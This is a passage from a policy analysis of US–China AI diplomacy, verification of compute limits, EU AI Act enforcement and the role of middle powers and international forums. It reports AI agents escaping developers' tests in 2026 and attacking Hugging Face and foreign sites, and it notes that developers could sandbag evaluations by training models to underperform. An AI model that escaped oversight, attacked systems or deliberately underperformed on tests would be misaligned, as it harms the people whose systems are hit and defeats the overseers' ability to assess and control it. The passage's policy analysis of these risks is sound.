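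The reverse case is harder because many Chinese models are open-weight. If someone in a third country ran a copy of a Chinese model and it broke into a hospital in Ohio, the developer in Beijing wouldn't know. The hospital would have to discover the attack, and the US government would send the first message. China could help identify the model but couldn't switch it off. The channel could still help the two governments establish that China had not ordered the attack.

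### What a stronger agreement would need

An incident channel works reasonably well without verification, because each country benefits from sending honest warnings. Under an agreement to limit AI development, however, each government would fear that the other was continuing development in secret, so each would want a way to check.

Suppose the two countries agreed that nobody would train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations without joint safety tests. About 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could perform that many operations in three months. With servers and cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts. Satellites can spot data centres of that size, and electricity records can help show whether they are running. A developer could make detection harder by splitting the work among several smaller sites.

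The chip count would therefore have to be very accurate. If a country had the equivalent of a million H100s and inspectors missed 3% of them, the missing 30,000 would be almost enough for the forbidden training run. The United States could trace many American chips through sales records, but it would depend on Chinese records for Chinese chips. China would also be reluctant to declare chips smuggled past export controls if American officials could use the list to find the smugglers. The two governments might need to promise not to punish anyone for chips declared by a certain date.

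Inspectors in a data centre would also need to know what the chips were doing. Training used to be fairly easy to recognise because thousands of chips constantly exchanged data, whereas a model serving customers runs on many small, separate groups of chips. The difference is less clear now that developers do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and learn from the results. From outside, these attempts look a lot like serving customers.

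Researchers have proposed a stricter check. The developer would save the model's parameters at regular intervals during training, along with a record of the data used. It would give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each saved copy, which would reveal any later change. Inspectors would then choose a few intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and check whether the result was nearly the same. This could show that the declared training run took place, but it could not rule out an undeclared run elsewhere. It would also expose valuable secrets unless both countries trusted the computers on which inspectors repeated the training. Nobody has shown that two rival governments could do this at the scale of a frontier model.

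A limit on operations would also become less effective over time. At the rate of improvement assumed earlier, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need a third as many next year. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit or test the models directly.

A developer could undermine direct testing by submitting a weaker model than the one it uses, or by training a model to do badly on dangerous tasks. The two countries also have unequal access to each other's models. American testers can download many of the best Chinese models and examine them without needing permission, while Chinese testers can reach the best American ones only through their developers' services, which exclude users in China. The most capable American models may not be publicly available.

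For now, the two governments could exchange test methods, as Bessent proposed, and run the same tests on an open-weight model to see whether they got the same results. They could also rehearse a false alarm through the incident channel and declare their largest data centres, which satellites can already see. These steps wouldn't require much trust, and American–Soviet arms control began in much the same way. The 1972 agreements relied on satellites and other means that each country controlled itself, and extensive on-site inspections came only with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. AI negotiators may not have 15 years to work up to such inspections.

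### How much more is possible?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to give anything away. He still thinks the dialogue can build confidence and help each government understand the risks.

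Sisson did not expect a major breakthrough in November either, but thought even a modest agreement could be the basis for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the easiest next step is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do about them at home.

Yuyuan Tantian, an account with links to Chinese state media, was more hopeful. After talking to people on both sides, it concluded that the prospects for cooperation had improved over the previous few months. California state senator Jerry McNerney told it that his state could act before the federal government and build trust that others could extend. California could compare reporting rules with Chinese officials, but it can't negotiate a treaty. Given its links to state media, the account also has reason to emphasise Beijing's willingness to cooperate.

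McGuire is probably right about limits on AI development, which would require a verification system that neither government has started to build. He is less convincing if he also means the incident channel, because the governments could agree on a threshold and appoint staff without giving up any advantage. The larger obstacle to the channel may be how officials think about incidents. Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, although OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier. An official who believes this is unlikely to build a good system for reporting American accidents.

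### What scientists' unofficial talks have produced

Scientists and former officials can discuss proposals that their governments aren't ready to put forward. The best-known forum is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which has brought together leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from China since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers. In Venice that September, the group called for international preparations for AI emergencies and research on verification.

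These statements are not binding, but they show that prominent experts from both countries can agree in more detail than their governments have. Two of the red lines, on self-copying and cyberattacks, resemble China's draft export bans of October 2026. The scientists may have influenced those bans, although Chinese officials could easily have arrived at them on their own.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its work includes a shared glossary. This would be useful in the official talks because the two governments have not yet defined an "incident" and don't use the same name for the technology.

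## What does a focus on two countries leave out?

A focus on the United States and China leaves out most of the people AI affects, several governments that control things developers need, and problems that have little to do with which country leads. It is still the right focus for limits on training frontier models, because no such limit could work without both governments. But other governments can do a lot about market rules, testing and harms to users. The European Union, for example, has had the legal power to enforce its rules on American and Chinese developers since August 2026.

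### The case for putting the two countries first

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the US and China account for about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. If the other 191 UN members signed a treaty limiting how developers train models, it would bind Mistral, Cohere, LG AI Research, Naver and the Technology Innovation Institute, and perhaps the work Google DeepMind does in London. Mistral's newest model scored 20 points below the best American one on the Artificial Analysis index, so the treaty would mostly restrict developers that are not close to the most dangerous capabilities.

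Two governments can also reach an agreement faster than 193, and each can give orders to its own companies.

However, an agreement between only the United States and China would not last indefinitely. In April 2026, the European developer Mistral was about 16 months behind the frontier. If the two countries banned a new capability, Mistral could reach it in about that time by progressing at the same pace. It would probably take longer without leaders to follow, but other governments would eventually have to join for the agreement to last.

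People outside the US and China already bear some of the risk. The agents that escaped from developers' tests in 2026 attacked European and Australian sites as well as American ones, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that an apparent AI-enabled attack on Canadian government systems affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. The planned US–China incident channel would not warn Canada or Australia about such an attack unless the US or Chinese government chose to pass the warning on.

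### The European Union's AI Act

The EU is the clearest example of a government that regulates frontier developers it does not host. The strictest duties in its AI Act cover models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's and low enough to cover the Chinese models that used the most compute. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

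Developers must tell the European Commission when they know they are building such a model, and must assess and reduce its risks. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed a code of practice for doing this.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Anthropic could face an EU fine of nearly $2 billion if its annual turnover reached its annualised revenue of $65 billion.

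The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their agents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Office later asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

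News reports differ on how far this has gone. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, described an investigation in October. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quoted a Commission spokesperson in December as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information". Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January.

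The Commission may not be able to punish these incidents, because the attacks began during tests and some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the EU can act only after a model escapes. Bloomberg's sources suggested a broader argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument succeeded, the EU could influence the precautions developers take in California before anything goes wrong.

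The AI Office may also be too small for the job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain wanted at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In November, it and other groups argued in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to check those claims. The staffing estimate and the letter both come at least partly from Pour Demain, but the concern is reasonable because a company under investigation supplies much of the evidence about its own model.

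Employees could provide some of the missing evidence. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure tool that people who work with developers can use to report possible violations. Companies that build products on general-purpose models have their own channel for complaints.

The Commission also has to consider how Washington would react. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and could respond with tariffs. Forcing a popular model off the market would also hurt European businesses. For now, the Act is most useful for getting information from developers.

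### Chipmaking, testing and Gulf money

The Netherlands and Taiwan have more direct power over computing supply than most larger countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government let the licence to sell one to China lapse. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's and Google's. In June 2025 Taiwan began requiring its companies to get a licence before supplying Huawei or SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

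The Dutch or Taiwanese government could in theory supply only developers that accept safety tests. But neither could easily threaten American customers, because ASML's machines contain American parts and Taiwan depends on American weapons for its defence. Both have used their power over supply mainly against China and in line with American policy.

Britain's main contribution is testing. The National Cyber Security Centre measured how far public models could get in a simulated attack on a company. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, over 18 months the best models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and a full attempt cost about £65. When UK AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, they found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

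British testers can warn the public about a dangerous model but cannot block its release. Good tests still influence other governments, because few countries have the staff to run their own.

The Gulf states offer money, energy and sites for data centres. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. Stanford HAI lists the United Arab Emirates among Stargate's partner countries, along with Britain, Argentina, South Korea, India and Norway. A large investor could demand safety conditions, but a developer with other willing investors could refuse them. The data centres also need chips that the United States can refuse to license. Gulf governments therefore have more say over where companies build data centres than over what companies do in them.

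### National efforts to build models

Many countries are trying to depend less on foreign developers. Stanford HAI's count of publicly reported models, including small ones, is broader than its count of notable models. Its figures for state-backed AI supercomputers show where governments have paid for computing power.

| Region | Models released by 2025 | State-backed AI supercomputers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
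| United States | 1,618 | 41 (including Canada) |
| China | 849 | 85 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 666 | 44 |
| East Asia and the Pacific, without China | 330 | 27 |
| Canada | 125 | Included with the United States |
| Middle East and North Africa | 74 | 3 |
| South Asia | 21 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 8 |

About a third of these models come from outside the United States and China. Most are far from the frontier, and the number of supercomputers does not indicate their size. The count leaves out the growing number of models built for African languages, such as AfroLM and EthioLLM, so it understates work in the region where documentation is poorest.

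Several of the best-known projects, including Chile's Latam-GPT and Singapore's SEA-LION, are meant to serve their regions, which is a different purpose from OpenAI's or Anthropic's. A smaller model that handles local languages well may be more useful there than a slightly more capable American one.

Keeping up with the frontier is a much harder aim. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of the most advanced training grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. If a government could afford a frontier training run today, the same budget would cover only between a quarter and a twelfth of one in two years. European governments' AI contracts from 2013 to 2024 came to about $3.7 billion in Stanford's data. Anthropic spent more than twice that on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The European figure omits some support, such as subsidies to companies, but this is unlikely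 to close the gap.

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise smaller countries not to try to match the leaders. They recommend running models on domestic computers, sharing the cost of larger projects with neighbours, and negotiating guarantees of access. A country could also keep open-weight models ready as a backup, which would have reduced the effect of the June 2026 access restriction. A backup protects a country from losing service but gives it no influence over how developers train the next model. The backup may also be a Chinese model, and using it could cause trouble with the United States.

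Canada combines domestic capacity with narrower laws and coalitions on particular issues, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. Its government is also spending $150 million on Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. Funding safety research is a plausible way for a country without a frontier developer to influence frontier AI, because American and Chinese companies could adopt a good safety method without giving up any control.

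### South Korea, Singapore and India as intermediaries

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that some countries can gain influence because AI models are hard to understand. Even developers can't fully explain why a model gives a particular answer, and the United States and China can't verify each other's claims about their systems. Governments therefore have to rely on audits, certificates and disclosure rules. Countries that both sides trust to run these could become intermediaries. Tran examines three countries, each with a different strategy.

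South Korea hedges and delays choosing between the United States and China. It sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024, but it relies on the United States for security. When American export controls threatened Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China, South Korea obtained waivers that let the factories keep receiving American equipment. The waivers gave the companies time to decide where to invest.

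Singapore chooses its partners issue by issue, working with the United States, China and the EU on separate projects without joining a bloc. Tran calls this selective alignment. Many of the region's undersea cables and data centres are in Singapore, so companies have a practical reason to follow its standards. Industry groups have used its AI governance framework, first published in 2019, as a template.

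India tries to change what the negotiations are about, a strategy Tran calls normative intermediation. As host of the G20 summit in 2023, it emphasised development and inclusion over security. Tran reports that similar language appeared in later international talks.

South Korea provides the best evidence, because the waivers were a clear concession from a great power. But the United States revoked them in August 2025 and then granted approvals one year at a time. Tran also mentions South Korea's favourable status under the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration abandoned before it took effect. These cases suggest that an intermediary can gain time but may later lose the concessions it wins.

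The evidence for the other two is weaker. Companies have used Singapore's framework, but that does not show the framework changed American or Chinese policy, and many developing countries would probably have raised development without India. None of the three has yet verified an AI claim that one great power made to the other, which is the most valuable role in Tran's theory. A Singaporean audit that both the American and Chinese governments accepted would be much better evidence.

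Tran acknowledges that three cases are only a start, and doesn't claim to have a complete causal theory or assume that the countries planned these strategies. The paper leaves out important cases such as the EU, Canada, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

Research ties suggest a different set of intermediaries. Gallo and colleagues found that in the two decades to 2021, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both countries in AI research, while South Korea, Singapore and India moved towards China and away from the United States. These findings don't refute Tran, because they concern research and not diplomacy, but they suggest that a country can be an intermediary in diplomacy without being one in research.

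### What the wider forums can do

In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven major AI governance initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declarations from the first two AI summits. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, had joined none of them, while seven rich countries had joined all seven. The count left out UN agreements such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which nearly every country had adopted, so it measured exclusion only from initiatives with fewer members.

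The figure is now out of date. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Every UN member can take part in the dialogue, but taking part does not give a country any control over OpenAI or DeepSeek. Stanford HAI reports that more than half of the national AI strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies.

| Forum | Members | Powers | Results |
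|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving as individuals | Assesses evidence, without prescribing policy | Set up by the General Assembly in 2025 |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discussion | Gives every member a place in the talks |
| AI summits | Governments, companies and others the host invites | Declarations and voluntary commitments | Company safety commitments, a scientific report, national testing institutes |
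| World AI Cooperation Organization | Countries that choose to join | Coordination, under China's 2025 proposal | A Chinese-led alternative to Western forums |
| Technology Stability Board | Not settled | Would test models before release | Proposed by Canada |

The summits have the best record on frontier models. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) credit them with company commitments at Seoul in 2024, an international scientific report, and the creation of the British and American safety institutes. Their memo drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, and its many co-authors include people from Google DeepMind, so they are not entirely neutral judges. Some of these results might have come about without a summit.

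The memo recommends that future summits have two tracks. A core group would discuss advanced AI, with membership based on factors such as national capability, expertise and authority over leading developers. The host would invite more countries to a separate track on wider public benefits. This would keep the most important talks small enough to be useful, but many of the 118 excluded countries would take part only in the discussion that matters less for frontier models.

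A broader agenda also has drawbacks. The Paris summit in February 2025 covered work and culture as well as safety. Stanford HAI reports that 60 countries signed its declaration on inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Gallo and colleagues describe it as a way for China to lead the coordination of international AI regulation. Unlike the sponsors of most forums, China can give orders to eight frontier developers, so any rule it accepted there could affect their models. But the United States is unlikely to take part, and some countries may join for access to Chinese technology without wanting Chinese-led rules.

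Canada's proposed board would evaluate AI models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. It resembles the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system but can't force its members to follow its recommendations and relies on national regulators to apply them. An AI version would face a harder problem, because the national regulators with authority over the leading developers are mostly American and Chinese.

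On 22 September 2026, Canada and 19 other countries signed a statement asking UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and "enable verification". Trump told the General Assembly the same day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio*). Prime Minister Mark Carney discussed AI with Xi in November, but the Canadian account of their talks included no mechanism or timetable for cooperation (EconoTimes, 2026, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*). In December, Canada's AI minister called the board urgent but would not confirm that it would be set up.

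### Which problems get attention

Governments that see AI mainly as a contest between the United States and China have the most reason to study what affects that contest. It is harder to prove how this view affects their study of other subjects.

| Problem | Likely effect of the two-country focus | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | More attention | Evidence: repeated export rules since 2022 |
| Relative capability | More attention | Evidence: American government tests estimate China's lag |
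| Military advantage | More attention | Evidence: the presidents' talks on nuclear and other weapons |
| Access to models | Less attention | Some evidence: the June 2026 restriction made no exception for allies |
| Labour | Less attention | Argument |
| Language coverage | Less attention | Evidence of a gap, but only argument about its cause |
| Harms in use | Less attention | Argument |
| Concentration of power in companies | Less attention | Argument |

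Labour appears more often on agendas that other countries set. The Paris summit had a track on the future of work, and a 2025 summit in Kigali discussed how AI could disrupt African labour markets. But these are only a few meetings, and American and Chinese officials also worry about jobs at home. A better test would compare how much time governments and international bodies spend on each subject before and after they start describing AI as a race.

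Regulating harmful uses of AI is a clearer example of what a government can do without a frontier developer. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about apps that make such images. Models far behind the frontier can generate these images, so an agreement on advanced training would not help the victims.

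One objection to the two-country view is that it treats companies as national assets. An American official who wants to beat China has a reason to help OpenAI, Anthropic and Google grow, even if their size gives a few executives too much power over customers and governments. Inviting companies to international talks could increase that power. Leading AI companies addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026, while most countries have no seat on it. But developers know things about their models that governments don't, so negotiators would struggle without them.

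Middle powers do not always want a broader agenda. The 20-country statement in September covered frontier models, escaped agents and unauthorised access to computer systems, much like the US–China dialogue. Its signatories included South Africa and Turkey as well as rich European countries. On these issues, they mainly wanted a part in decisions that the two governments were making without them.
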